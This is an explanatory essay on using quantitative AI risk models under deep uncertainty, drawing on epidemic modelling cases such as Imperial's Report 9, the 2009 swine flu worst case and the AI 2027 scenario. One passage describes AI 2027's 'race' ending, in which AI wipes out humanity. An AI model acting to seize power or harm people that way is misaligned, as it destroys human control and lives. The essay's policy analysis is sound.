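# How quantitative AI risk models should inform policy under deep uncertainty

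## Quantitative risk models and deep uncertainty

A quantitative AI risk model estimates how often an AI system will contribute to some kind of harm and how large the harm will be. The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the safety commitments that 16 AI developers signed at a summit in Seoul all now call on the makers of the most capable systems to assess severe risks, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks or AI help with biological weapons, but they mostly leave the method open. The code of practice that accompanies the EU law asks for "state of the art" risk modelling, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the code does not define the phrase and that the field has no agreed meaning for it.

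An insurer can check a flood risk model against flood records, but nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe that way, because the catastrophes have not happened and regulation aims to prevent them. According to Jackson and colleagues, no one can show that an untested model is valid, and waiting for the test means waiting for the disaster. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) describes the problem as a choice for officials between acting on thin evidence and waiting for proof that could come after the damage.

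Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. So it is possible to produce an estimate, but policymakers also need to know how far to rely on it. Epidemic modelling is a useful comparison because modellers have spent decades advising governments in a hurry, and outsiders can check much of what they said against what happened.

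### Two simple models

The simplest transmission model divides a population into people who can still catch a disease, people who have it and can pass it on, and people who have recovered and are immune. It then moves people from one group to the next over time. How fast people catch the disease depends on how often they meet and how easily the infection passes when they do. Modellers sum this up in the reproduction number, R, the average number of new infections each case causes.

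An outbreak grows when R, the average number of people each case infects, is above 1, and shrinks when it is below 1. If an outbreak starts with 100 cases and R is 2, the tenth round of transmission alone produces about 102,000 new infections. If R is 1.5, that round produces about 5,800. Both figures ignore the immunity that builds up and slows a real epidemic. R also depends on more than the germ. It falls when people stay at home, for example, so a government comparing policies wants to know how each would change it.

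A modeller estimates deaths by multiplying infections by the infection fatality ratio, the number of deaths per infection. At a ratio of 1%, those 102,000 infections lead to roughly 1,000 deaths, and at 0.5%, about 500. The ratio is hard to estimate because the count of infections has to include people who never took a test. More complex models, including the one behind Imperial College London's Report 9 of March 2020, still need both quantities.

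AI risk models usually start from a different piece of arithmetic. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk as a product of three terms:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Suppose, using invented numbers, that criminals make 200 attempts a year to shut down hospital computer systems, that 2% of the attempts succeed, and that each success costs $5 million. The equation gives an expected harm of 200 × 0.02 × $5 million, or $20 million a year. Suppose an AI system then draws in more criminals and makes them more skilled, so that attempts rise to 300 and 4% succeed. Expected harm triples to $60 million, because attempts rise by half and the success rate doubles. The extra $40 million is the effect of uplift, which is how much using an AI system increases a person's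 ability to cause harm. Murray and colleagues, of the research organisation SaferAI, then break the success term into the separate steps of an attack.

The result is an average, and very different risks can have the same average. An attack that costs $100 billion and has a 1-in-5,000 chance of happening each year also comes to $20 million a year, yet few regulators would treat it as the same problem as a steady series of hospital shutdowns. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) returns to Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 definition, under which a risk consists of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. It helps to consider these three components separately because risks with the same average can differ in all of them.

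An AI's high score on a test of hacking skill is evidence about one or two of the equation's inputs, perhaps the success probability. How much the score should change the estimates of those inputs depends on who the attackers are and how well the hospitals defend themselves. Touzet and colleagues complain that most public attempts at risk estimation stop at the score, which leaves regulators without an estimate of harm.

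### What makes uncertainty deep

Even if every number in the first hospital example is exactly right, the outcome varies by chance from year to year. If attempts succeed or fail independently, there will be between two and six successful attacks in about four years out of five. Anyone who knows the odds can plan for this variation. The numbers may also contain ordinary measurement error. For example, hospitals that keep poor accounts may record the cost of an attack as $5 million when it is really $6 million. Better records reduce this error.

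In a harder case, some security experts expect AI to make attacks on hospitals much easier, while others expect it to help hospitals find their weak points before attackers do. No past period is similar enough to the coming one to settle the question. Officials also disagree about how to weigh a patient's death against the harm from delaying a useful product. Better records of past attacks will do little to resolve either disagreement.

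In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight complained that people used the word "risk" both for what they can measure and for what they cannot. He kept "risk" for the measurable kind and "uncertainty" for the rest, and held that a measurable uncertainty "is not in effect an uncertainty at all." His argument was about business profit. A firm that knows the odds across many ventures can treat its losses as a regular cost, like rent, and competitors will do the same, so known odds cannot explain why some firms make a profit. Usage has since changed a great deal. Much of what regulators now call AI risk is uncertainty in Knight's sense, and calling it risk can make the odds sound better known than they are.

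"Deep uncertainty" has a wider meaning than Knight's term. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND study, examines how to analyse policies whose effects last for decades. It followed well-known failures of prediction, including the *Limits to Growth* study and the general surprise at how the Cold War ended. It defines uncertainty as deep when experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities of its inputs, or how to value the outcomes. It pairs this definition with robust decision making, a method that looks for policies that do reasonably well across many possible futures.

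Under this definition, disagreement among confident experts is enough to leave a regulator in deep uncertainty, even if one of them is right. The last part of the definition concerns values, so no amount of data about attacks or infections would remove uncertainty about them.

Warren Walker and colleagues, also in 2003, placed uncertainty on a scale from complete certainty to total ignorance. Toward the shallow end, analysts can attach probabilities to a few possible futures. Further along, they can describe the futures but not say how likely each one is. At the deep end, there are too many plausible futures to list, or people know only that they do not know. A single regulatory question can involve several levels of uncertainty. For example, analysts can predict next year's volume of phishing emails fairly well, but it is much harder to predict what those emails will do once AI agents write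 and answer most of them.

Catastrophic AI risk seems to meet each part of the definition. Jackson and colleagues report that experts disagree about both the structure of the scenarios and the values of the main inputs. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find no stable scientific consensus, which they attribute to the pace of technical change. Touzet and colleagues add a cause specific to AI. Developers produce a model by fitting a vast number of values to data, so unlike engineers who design an aircraft part by part, they have no blueprint from which to predict its behavior.

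People who accept all this still disagree about how to use quantitative estimates. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, warns that advice based on predictions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions under these conditions. Touzet and colleagues think modelling is one of the better ways to reduce the uncertainty. The two views are closer than they seem. Murray and colleagues argue that a risk model is useful even before anyone puts numbers in it, because building one forces people to write down how a capability would lead to harm and shows which step they know least about. A regulator could use a model for this purpose while placing little faith in its final risk estimate.

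### Doubt about values and doubt about causes

Modellers distinguish parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the values put into a model, from other kinds of uncertainty. Early in an outbreak, for example, nobody knows the reproduction number, R, precisely, so a modeller runs the calculation with low, middle and high values and reports how far the results spread.

Structural uncertainty is doubt about whether the model contains the right causes and relations. *Model uncertainty, the COVID-19 pandemic, and the science-policy interface* (Thorén and Gerlee, 2024) gives an example from the pandemic. Models for short-term prediction typically assumed that the virus would not change. Then the alpha variant emerged in England in November 2020 and spread about 30% more readily than the original strain. Omicron later reached most of the world's countries around six weeks after it was detected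 in South Africa. A modeller could have tried every plausible value of the reproduction number, R, for the old strain and still have missed these waves, because the model did not include the possibility of a new strain.

The modellers had reasons for the omission. The number of possible variants is enormous and which ones appear depends largely on chance, so including them all would have made the model's ranges too wide to be useful. Thorén and Gerlee accept that every model must leave some uncertainties out. They worry that modellers often choose which ones to leave out based on convenience or expertise, when the officials who rely on the results may care most about those. For example, a health minister wants to know what happens to hospitals that run near their limit for months, which a model of infections may not cover.

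### How far epidemics are a guide

Epidemic modellers largely agree on the basic mechanism, in which infection passes between people, who then recover or die. They disagree about parameter values, how people will behave and how the pathogen will change. AI risk modellers have no such common starting point. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, list several ways to model how an AI capability leads to harm and find no consensus on which method suits which risk. When two groups model the same scenario differently, their results are hard to compare.

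Epidemic data also arrive quickly, with case counts available within days and deaths within weeks, so a forecast for next month can be checked next month. During the pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention gathered forecasts from many groups that had worked from the same data. Thorén and Gerlee use these forecasts to show how much modelling assumptions alone can change a prediction. Anyone could later compare each forecast with the actual count.

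There is little data to check forecasts of AI catastrophes against. The absence of events carries some information, and Murray and colleagues observe that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the risk. But that limit is high. If the yearly chance of an event were constant, thirty years without one would still be compatible, at the usual 95% standard, with a chance of nearly 10% a year. The regulator also wants to know whether AI is changing that chance, and if it is, the assumption of a constant chance is wrong.

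The evidence is better for some AI risks than for others. Cybersecurity experts can draw on decades of breach reports and vulnerability databases, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out, whereas experts on biological attack have to reason about events that have never occurred. But the common vulnerability trackers typically do not record whether AI played a part. To estimate uplift, a modeller also needs to know how attackers perform without AI, and Jackson and colleagues expect that baseline to disappear as attackers routinely use AI. An essential part of the data may therefore get worse over time, whereas epidemic data usually improve as an outbreak goes on.

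AI risk can also involve attackers who adapt deliberately. Epidemics change too, because viruses evolve and the public changes its behaviour when it hears bad news, but a virus changes through mutation and selection, without a plan. An attacker can study a safeguard and look for a way around it, and defenders respond in turn. Most current AI risk models capture one moment in this contest, with a typical attack against an assumed defence. AI systems also change from one release to the next, so an estimate may describe a product that its developer has already replaced.

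The practices that carry over best from epidemic modelling are therefore those that do not depend on fast data, such as stating assumptions, saying which causes a model leaves out, and running several different models on the same question. Jackson and colleagues draw the last of these parallels themselves. When models with different assumptions agree, there is some reason for confidence, and when they disagree, comparing them shows which assumption the results depend on. Jackson and colleagues add that two models might differ widely on the expected damage and still rank the available safeguards in the same order, which may be enough for a particular decision.

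Scoring models on their past predictions transfers much less well to AI. Epidemiologists can combine models by giving more weight to those that have predicted better, and Jackson and colleagues would like AI modellers to do the same. Without outcomes to compare predictions against, though, someone has to choose the weights by judgement. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence if they all rely on the same few experts. AI modellers can at least score their smaller predictions. Murray and colleagues say that if a model implies a tenfold rise in cyber damages and the yearly figures do not change, that is a clear reason to review the model. However, a group's good record on everyday cybercrime would only modestly support its estimate of a catastrophe that comes about in a different way.

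Advising now and correcting later is probably the riskiest habit to copy. It suits an epidemic because a mistaken projection shows up in the case counts within weeks, often in time to change course. A regulator who relies on a mistaken AI risk estimate may see nothing unusual until the harm occurs.

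## Forecasts, scenarios and worst cases

Anyone can score a forecast against what later happened. A projection is harder to score because it is a model's account of what would happen under stated conditions, which may never occur. Officials and journalists have mistakenly scored some of the best-known numbers in epidemic modelling as forecasts.

*Scenario design for infectious disease projections* (Runge, Shea and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes forecasts from projections. A forecast states what the forecaster expects, with no conditions attached, and is most useful as a set of probabilities over outcomes. "Hospitals will probably admit 4,000 to 9,000 patients next week, with a 10% chance of more" is a forecast. "If schools close on Monday, admissions will peak at about 6,000" is a projection, and the school closure is its scenario. A modeller working with scenarios runs the model once with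 schools closed and once with them open, and takes no position on which will happen. A forecaster must allow for both possibilities in the probabilities.

UK modellers make finer distinctions. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a committee of academics called SPI-M-O modelled the epidemic for the government. *Redefining pandemic preparedness* (Nunes, Thommes and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop at which Marc Baguelin of Imperial College London, one of the committee's modellers, described its work. The committee regularly produced continuations of present trends, which held the current rate of spread constant and ran it forward for two to six weeks. (Baguelin uses the word "projection" only for this kind of figure, which is narrower than its use here.) If hospitals admit 1,000 people a day and the number doubles every week, the continuation is 4,000 a day in two weeks. Such figures help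 show when hospitals would run out of beds, but the most alarming ones are the least likely to come true, because governments act on them and frightened people stay at home.

Modellers use scenarios to work out what would happen if conditions changed, such as a government lifting restrictions in May. A reasonable worst case is a severe but plausible scenario that planners choose to prepare for, such as one in which few people follow the rules or accept a vaccine. Such a scenario helps a health service estimate how many beds and ventilators it might need. Baguelin also distinguishes the nowcast, an estimate of how many people have the disease today, which is uncertain too.

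Baguelin says SPI-M-O does not produce forecasts in the strict sense. Future infections depend on public behaviour, government policy and the biology of the virus, which lie outside its remit, and people can respond to a published forecast in ways that make it wrong. The press and public widely took its scenarios for predictions anyway. The committee's caution is reasonable, but a hospital manager who receives three scenarios still has to decide how many beds to staff, which requires a view about which scenario is most likely. If the modellers do not offer one, the manager has to form one, perhaps by picking the middle scenario.

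### Report 9

Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) compared policies for Great Britain and the United States in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, the Imperial College paper known as Report 9. They published it on 16 March 2020, when the world had 6,470 confirmed Covid-19 deaths.

They adapted a simulation they had built to plan for pandemic influenza. It follows simulated people who live in households, go to schools or workplaces and meet others nearby. Their ages and household sizes come from census data. About a third of infections happen at home, a third at school or work and a third in the wider community. The team set the initial reproduction number at 2.4, based on the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan, and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. They estimated from Chinese cases that 0.9% of infected people in Great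 Britain would die, with a 95% range of 0.4% to 1.4%.

In the scenario with no response, 81% of the population catches the virus. Great Britain had about 65 million people, so if 0.9% of those infected die, a rough estimate of the death toll is 65 million × 0.81 × 0.009, or about 474,000. The full simulation, which accounted for age and location, gave 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. Neither total included extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals, although demand for intensive care would have peaked at more than 30 times the supply.

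The other scenarios fell into two groups. Under mitigation, a government slows the epidemic without stopping its growth. Under suppression, it pushes the reproduction number below 1 and tries to keep it there until a vaccine arrives. In the suppression runs, social distancing began whenever weekly new intensive care cases passed a chosen trigger and stopped when they fell to a quarter of that number. This cycle repeated over two years.

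| Scenario for Great Britain, reproduction number 2.4 | Deaths |
|---|---|
| No response | 510,000 |
| Mitigation: isolation of cases, household quarantine, distancing of over-70s | about 250,000 |
| Suppression: isolation of cases, household quarantine, distancing of everyone | 85,000 to 98,000 |
| Suppression: isolation of cases, distancing of everyone, school and university closures | 12,000 to 53,000 |
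| Suppression: all four measures | 8,700 to 39,000 |

The ranges for suppression come from varying the trigger between 60 and 400 cases a week. Waiting for more cases before acting led to more deaths in nearly every run.

Ferguson and colleagues called the absence of any response "unlikely", and elsewhere in the paper they wrote that people would very probably change their behaviour even without government orders. Yet in the same paragraph as "unlikely", they wrote that in an unmitigated epidemic "we would predict approximately 510,000 deaths in GB". The figure therefore depended on a condition they expected not to be met. The word "would" makes the sentence conditional, which is clear to anyone who reads the whole paragraph. But "predict" suggests a forecast, and "unlikely" comes several sentences earlier. A journalist who quoted only the sentence with the number would have left out that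 Ferguson and colleagues thought the scenario unlikely.

The no-response scenario served as a baseline. An article from AIER, a free-market research institute in the United States, points out that calculating how many lives a policy saves in the model requires a figure for deaths without it. For instance, with all four measures and a trigger of 200 cases a week, the simulation gave 24,000 deaths, so by that calculation the policy saves 486,000 lives. That number is large partly because the baseline is unrealistic. If people had stayed at home voluntarily, fewer would have died without the policy, so the policy would have saved fewer lives.

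The case for suppression could be made without the projection of 510,000 deaths with no response. Ferguson and colleagues described the failure of mitigation as perhaps their most significant conclusion. Even the best mitigation they examined led to about 250,000 deaths and needed eight times as many intensive care beds as the country could provide. Governments were seriously considering mitigation, so critics who dismissed the no-response scenario as fanciful still had to answer this comparison between real options. The recommendation itself was weaker. Ferguson and colleagues concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time", having said that they would not consider its economic or ethical implications. Their projections could show that mitigation would overwhelm hospitals, but recommending suppression also required a judgement about those implications. Critics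 also attacked the sensitivity of Imperial's code, but even flawless code would not have stopped readers from confusing projections with forecasts.

### How 20,000 became a retraction

On 25 March 2020, two days after the UK government announced a lockdown, the chair of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee asked Neil Ferguson whether he had a projection of deaths. Ferguson replied that his team had assessed in its 16 March report that deaths were unlikely to exceed about 20,000 under what was effectively a lockdown, and that the number could be substantially lower. He added that this was not a detailed projection from the latest data (transcript: *UK science, research and technology capability and influence in global disease outbreaks*, 2020).

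The *Washington Examiner* ran a headline saying that the scientist who had predicted 500,000 deaths "revises to 20K or fewer". The Daily Wire made the same claim in its headline, *Epidemiologist Behind Highly-Cited Coronavirus Model Drastically Downgrades Projection*, although its article mentioned that the higher figures assumed no action. The misreading also reached the White House. Deborah Birx, who coordinated the US response, told a press conference on 26 March: "They've adjusted that number in the U.K. to 20,000." She said her team was studying the report in great detail to understand the adjustment (Washington Examiner, 2020).

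The Washington Examiner's *Imperial College scientist says 500K coronavirus death projection in UK remains unchanged* (2020) covered a correction that Ferguson posted the same day. He wrote that his estimate of the virus's lethality had not changed and that, if anything, the virus now looked slightly more transmissible. He still expected up to about 500,000 deaths without the new controls. The two numbers came from different scenarios, one without controls and one with the controls the government had just introduced.

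National Review (2020) defended Ferguson on the ground that Report 9's tables already contained totals below 20,000. In the main table, 17 of the 60 suppression runs did fall below that figure. With the reproduction number at its central value of 2.4, totals were that low only in runs where schools closed and the trigger was 100 intensive care cases a week or fewer. To give MPs the figure of 20,000, Ferguson had to judge that Britain's new policy resembled those runs more than the others. AIER points out that anyone who uses the table to make a prediction has to decide which row looks most like the real world. Ferguson had therefore retracted nothing, but he had moved some way from a projection toward a forecast.

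That judgement proved too optimistic, as the UK's count of hospital deaths passed 20,000 on 25 April. The higher count is not evidence for or against the figure of 510,000, because the condition for that figure no longer held. It is not clear evidence against the simulation either, because the lockdown may have started later in the epidemic than the measures did in the runs with few deaths.

### The swine flu worst case

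Britain had already had a similar misunderstanding over the "reasonable worst case" in its plan for pandemic influenza. The plan, written before 2009, allowed for half the population falling ill and 2.5% of those people dying, or 750,000 deaths in a country of 60 million. Officials did not intend this as an upper limit, and they warned in a planning document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) that much more serious pandemics were possible. They also left out the effect of countermeasures, which would depend on the virus, so the figure is closer to Report 9's no-response scenario than the term "reasonable worst case" suggests.

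When swine flu, a new H1N1 influenza virus, reached Britain in April 2009, the government asked its modellers for figures specific to that virus. On 16 July it published a reasonable worst case of 65,000 deaths. England's Chief Medical Officer, Liam Donaldson, said the figure was a basis for planning, not a prediction (The Independent, *NHS prepares for 65,000 deaths from swine flu*). Hine (2010), in *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic*, the official review of the UK response, found that some journalists reported the figure responsibly. Even so, many people thought the government was predicting 65,000 deaths.

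The government soon lowered its July worst case. In September, according to the health management magazine HSJ, officials still assumed that 30% of people would fall ill but cut the assumed death rate among them to 0.1%, which implies about 19,000 deaths. They issued a third set of assumptions in October. By 18 March 2010 the UK had recorded 457 deaths. The July worst case was about 142 times that number.

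Planners mean a worst case to be worse than what they expect, so a mild outcome does not prove that they chose a bad one. In July 2009 they also lacked the number they most needed, the total number of infections, because, as Hine explains, many infected people had no symptoms. Ten deaths among 10,000 known cases look like a fatality rate of 0.1%, but if another 90,000 people had undetected infections, the true rate is 0.01%. The July figure came out when the first wave was near its peak. The UK government's *Swine Flu Guidance for planners* (2009) put new cases in England at over 100,000 a week by the end of that month.

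But Hine identified a fault that did not depend on hindsight. The planners had set each input at its own reasonable worst value and then combined them. If the share of people who fall ill and the fatality rate each have a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding some high value, and the two are independent, the chance that both do is 1 in 100. The chance of at least as many deaths is higher, because a very high fatality rate with a moderate number of cases can produce the same toll. It is about 1 in 29 if both inputs follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale and are equally uncertain. Some of Hine's interviewees called the likelihood of the planned-for event "vanishingly small", which is too strong if the event is defined by deaths. Still, the combined scenario is much less likely than either input's worst value, and the chance falls further with each input that planners add at its worst value. The chance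 would be higher if severe viruses also tended to spread faster, but the officials who wrote the earlier plan knew of no such link.

Hine thought the phrase "reasonable worst case" misled people, because "reasonable" suggests that the outcome is fairly likely. She recommended that the health departments reconsider it. Once the first wave had ended and the data had improved, modellers forecast the second wave very accurately, but the government never used those forecasts in public because it stayed focused on the planning assumptions. This made the problem worse, because the public had no official forecast to compare with the worst case. Hine wanted future advisers to release forecasts regularly, partly so that no single figure would make news.

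Planning for the worst case was also expensive. Straight Statistics' *Flu deaths* puts spending on the pandemic at £1.2 billion. Hine judged the response proportionate overall, but several contributors told her it was hard to switch from a plan for a severe pandemic to a more moderate one. One vaccine manufacturer had agreed to a break clause in its contract, but another had refused. Hine advised ministers to choose consciously between equipping the country for the worst case and planning for the likeliest outcome while watching for signs of trouble. Ministers need more than a reasonable worst case to make that choice, because it comes with no probability.

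### Six purposes for a set of scenarios

Report 9 and the swine flu assumptions went to readers with different needs. Runge and colleagues argue that modellers should decide the purpose and audience of a set of scenarios before choosing the scenarios. They borrow from the design of experiments, where a researcher varies one or two factors and holds the rest constant. A factor can be an intervention, which the decision maker controls at least in part, or an uncertainty, which the decision maker does not control. They identify six purposes by combining interventions and uncertainties in different ways.

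A retrospective test of the scheme covered the first 17 rounds of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which began in December 2020. In each round, several teams ran their own models on a shared set of scenarios, usually four, and projected 3 to 24 months ahead.

| Purpose | What the scenarios vary | Hub rounds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision making | Interventions | 3 | Vaccination against distancing and masks, spring 2021 |
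| Sensitivity analysis | Uncertainties, to find which matter most | 1 | How far and how fast immunity fades |
| Situational awareness | Uncertainties, to show what may be coming | 6 | Severity and spread of the Omicron variant |
| Horizon scanning | Uncertainties, pushed to plausible extremes | 1 | A hypothetical new variant as immunity fades |
| Forecasting | Uncertainties, with a probability for each scenario | 0 | None |
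| Value of information | An intervention and an uncertainty | 6 | Which age groups should get boosters, with or without a new variant |

Runge and colleagues consider the value-of-information design the most important for decisions, because it tests whether the best option stays best when an uncertain factor changes. The ranking of interventions did not reverse in any of the Hub's six rounds of this type. That is reassuring for the officials who relied on those rounds, but Runge and colleagues wonder whether the teams had picked the uncertainties that mattered most. Report 9 similarly compared policies across values of the reproduction number. Combining all four measures gave the fewest deaths at every value, though the totals varied greatly. The ranking was therefore more robust than the death tolls, which made the headlines.

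The same scenarios can serve different purposes for different people. In the fourth round, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention could choose between promoting vaccination and promoting distancing, while a hospital administrator could use the results only to prepare. Purposes also changed over time. Runge and colleagues treated vaccination and mask use as interventions in the fourth round but as uncertainties in the fifth, because by May 2021 health agencies seemed resigned to whatever the public chose to do about them. In AI policy, a rule requiring safeguards would be an intervention for the regulator but an uncertainty for a developer planning next year's products.

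The evidence for the scheme is modest. Runge and colleagues, several of whom worked on the Hub, sorted the rounds in retrospect and found some of them hard to classify. This supports their main recommendation, to write down the purpose and audience when each round is designed. Doing so would add little work, since designing a round took a median of 32.5 days. According to *Informing pandemic response in the face of uncertainty*, the Hub's scenarios lasted 22 weeks on average before a change such as a new variant made their assumptions invalid.

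### Turning scenarios into a forecast

None of the Hub's rounds was meant to forecast, but Runge and colleagues think scenarios and forecasts are less distinct than epidemiologists tend to suggest. A set of scenarios becomes a forecast if it covers the important uncertainties and someone gives each scenario a probability.

Suppose a disease model gives 10,000 deaths in a mild scenario and 100,000 in a severe one. An adviser who thinks the mild scenario has a 70% chance gets an average of 0.7 × 10,000 + 0.3 × 100,000, or 37,000 deaths. Another adviser, using the same model but reversing the weights, gets 0.3 × 10,000 + 0.7 × 100,000, or 73,000. The advisers differ only in how likely they think each scenario is, but if they publish only the averages, they will appear to disagree about the disease itself.

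The average can also mislead by itself. Neither scenario leads to 37,000 deaths, and a health service that prepared for that number would have far too much capacity in one case and far too little in the other. The forecast is the full statement, a 70% chance of about 10,000 deaths and a 30% chance of about 100,000. (In a real forecast each scenario would have its own range as well.)

Leaving out a scenario can matter as much as giving one the wrong weight. If the first adviser has overlooked a 5% chance of 300,000 deaths, adding it and shrinking the other weights in proportion raises the average from 37,000 to about 50,000. Both errors are hard to avoid under deep uncertainty.

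Weights should change with evidence, even when the model stays the same. If the first adviser sees hospital data that are three times as likely in the severe scenario as in the mild one, the weight on the severe scenario rises from 30% to about 56% by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities. The average rises to about 61,000.

The events of March 2020 followed this pattern. Before the lockdown, a forecaster who gave equal chances to mitigation with 250,000 deaths and suppression with 20,000 would have expected 135,000 deaths on average. If the lockdown then persuaded the forecaster that suppression was 95% likely, the average would have dropped to 31,500. A newspaper could accurately report that the forecast had fallen by about three quarters, but it would be wrong to say that scientists had changed their minds about the virus, because only the expected policy had changed.

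A minister choosing between mitigation and suppression needs a separate projection for each policy, with probabilities only for what the government cannot control. An average of the two projections, weighted by an adviser's guess about which policy the minister will choose, does not help with that choice. A hospital does need the average, because it has to plan around a decision it does not control.

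### AI 2027

The best-known scenario in AI policy has had a reception much like Report 9's. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the next few years of AI. A fictional American company automates programming early in 2027, uses AI to speed up its own research, and has systems far more capable than any human by around the end of the year. The story then splits into a "race" ending, in which AI wipes out humanity, and a "slowdown" ending, in which people keep control.

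Although their story has two endings, like a pair of scenarios, Kokotajlo and his co-authors called it their best guess and said their goal was predictive accuracy, not recommendation. In Runge and colleagues' terms, they were aiming at a forecast, although a vivid story about extreme possibilities also serves as horizon scanning. A best guess can be the most likely single story and still be very unlikely, because each added detail could turn out differently.

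AI 2027 is titled after the year its authors thought most likely for the key advances when they published it. Their median estimates, the dates by which they saw a 50% chance, were later, and Kokotajlo's was 2028. The most likely year can come before the median because it may hold only a small share of the total probability. For example, a forecaster might give a 10% chance to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spread the rest thinly over later years. The most likely single year is then 2027, but the chance of arrival by the end of that year is only 30%, and the total does not pass 50% until 2029.

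Many readers nonetheless took the title as a prediction that superhuman AI would arrive in 2027. US Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read the story. That November, Kokotajlo wrote that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the story and that his own estimate was around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. At the end of December, the authors released a new model that put full automation of coding years later than their April model had, mainly because they now expected AI to help less with AI research before that point. *The Guardian* reported in January 2026 that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for the possible destruction of humanity.

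Unlike Ferguson in March 2020, Kokotajlo had changed his estimate. His median had moved by about two years, from 2028 to around 2030, but people who measured the change from the date in the title made it look larger. The outcome at the end of 2027 cannot settle whether the original forecast was good. If superhuman AI has not arrived by then, that will count much more heavily against someone who gave it a 90% chance than against someone who gave it a 30% chance.

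## How assumptions determine a projection

Epidemic modellers make many choices that their data do not settle, and those choices can explain most of the gap between two projected death tolls. They fall into four kinds. Measured inputs are values estimated from observations, such as household sizes in a census. Judged inputs are values that modellers or other experts choose because observations are missing or poor. Model structure is the choice of which causes and relations to include and which to leave out. Behavioural assumptions are about what people and governments will do, such as whether households will obey a quarantine.

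The table gives examples from two models that governments consulted in the spring of 2020. One is the simulation behind Imperial College London's Report 9. The other comes from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington.

| Kind of assumption | Imperial's simulation | IHME's first model |
|---|---|---|
| Measured input | Household sizes from the census | Daily counts of reported deaths |
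| Judged input | People with symptoms are 1.5 times as infectious as people without | In one version, a day with one type of closure in force counts as 0.67 of a day of unchecked growth |
| Structure | No separate spread inside care homes | Daily deaths rise and fall along a bell curve |
| Behaviour | Half of households comply with quarantine | Every state brings in full closures within a week and keeps them |

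Assumptions in AI risk models can be sorted the same way. In Murray and colleagues' risk equation, the number of attempts per year is an assumption about behaviour, and the chance of success is an input usually estimated by judgement. Multiplying the terms is a structural choice, and a risky one if the steps of an attack depend on each other.

Each kind of assumption can determine much of the answer before any local data arrive. Even measured inputs can have this effect, because someone has to decide what to count. Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020), in *Caution Warranted*, point out that Italy reported only hospital deaths, and that excess deaths in Bergamo were several times the official Covid-19 count. If true deaths are three times reported deaths, even a curve that fits the reported deaths well will give only a third of the true total.

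Inputs chosen by judgment matter because small differences compound. In the earlier example of an outbreak that starts with 100 cases, a modeller who picks a reproduction number of 2.2 instead of 2 gets about 266,000 new infections in the tenth round instead of 102,000. The model's structure matters too, because a model in which immunity never fades cannot produce a second epidemic among people who have recovered. Assuming that closures will last until the virus has gone likewise rules out a wave caused by reopening.

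### What 19 inputs did to Report 9

*The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code* (Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues, 2021) tested how much the inputs alone could change the results of CovidSim, the code behind Report 9. CovidSim has 940 inputs, and testing every combination of just two values for each would take so many runs that the number has 283 digits, so the researchers had to shorten the list of inputs.

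Many of the inputs, such as those for vaccination, were not used in the Covid-19 runs. With advice from Imperial's team, Edeling and colleagues picked 60 to vary in exploratory runs and kept the 19 that proved influential. They gave each a range, based on data or expert opinion, and treated every value in the range as equally likely. They ran the simulation 3,000 times for each of two scenarios, using an algorithm that concentrated the runs on the inputs that mattered most.

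Both scenarios used all four of Report 9's measures. In the stricter one, the reproduction number was 2.4 and the closures and distancing began at 60 new intensive care cases a week. In the looser one, the reproduction number was 2.6 and the closures and distancing began at 400 cases a week.

Report 9 projected 8,700 deaths for the stricter scenario, and a later version of the code gives 9,500 with the same inputs. The average across the new runs was almost double that, with a long tail reaching five or six times the Report 9 figure. In both scenarios, the result with Report 9's inputs was near the bottom of the middle 68% of outcomes, so about five-sixths of the distribution would be above it. This is probably partly because some of Imperial's values were optimistic compared with the ranges used in the new runs. For example, Report 9 assumed that people with symptoms isolated after one day,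 while the range was half a day to three and a half days.

Edeling and colleagues measured amplification by comparing the relative spread (standard deviation divided by mean) of the model's inputs with that of its projected deaths. The inputs had an average relative spread of about 0.20. Projected deaths had a relative spread of 0.61 in the stricter scenario, about three times as much, and 0.39 in the looser one, about twice as much. The paper's headline figure of "up to 300%" refers to this threefold amplification, not to a 300% error in Report 9's death tolls.

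Three inputs accounted for about half of the variation in deaths in the stricter scenario and two-thirds in the looser one: the time between infection and becoming infectious, the delay before a sick person isolates, and how far distancing reduces contacts in the community. The first is a property of the virus, but the other two depend on what people do, and CWI, the Dutch research institute where Edeling works, notes that government policy can influence them.

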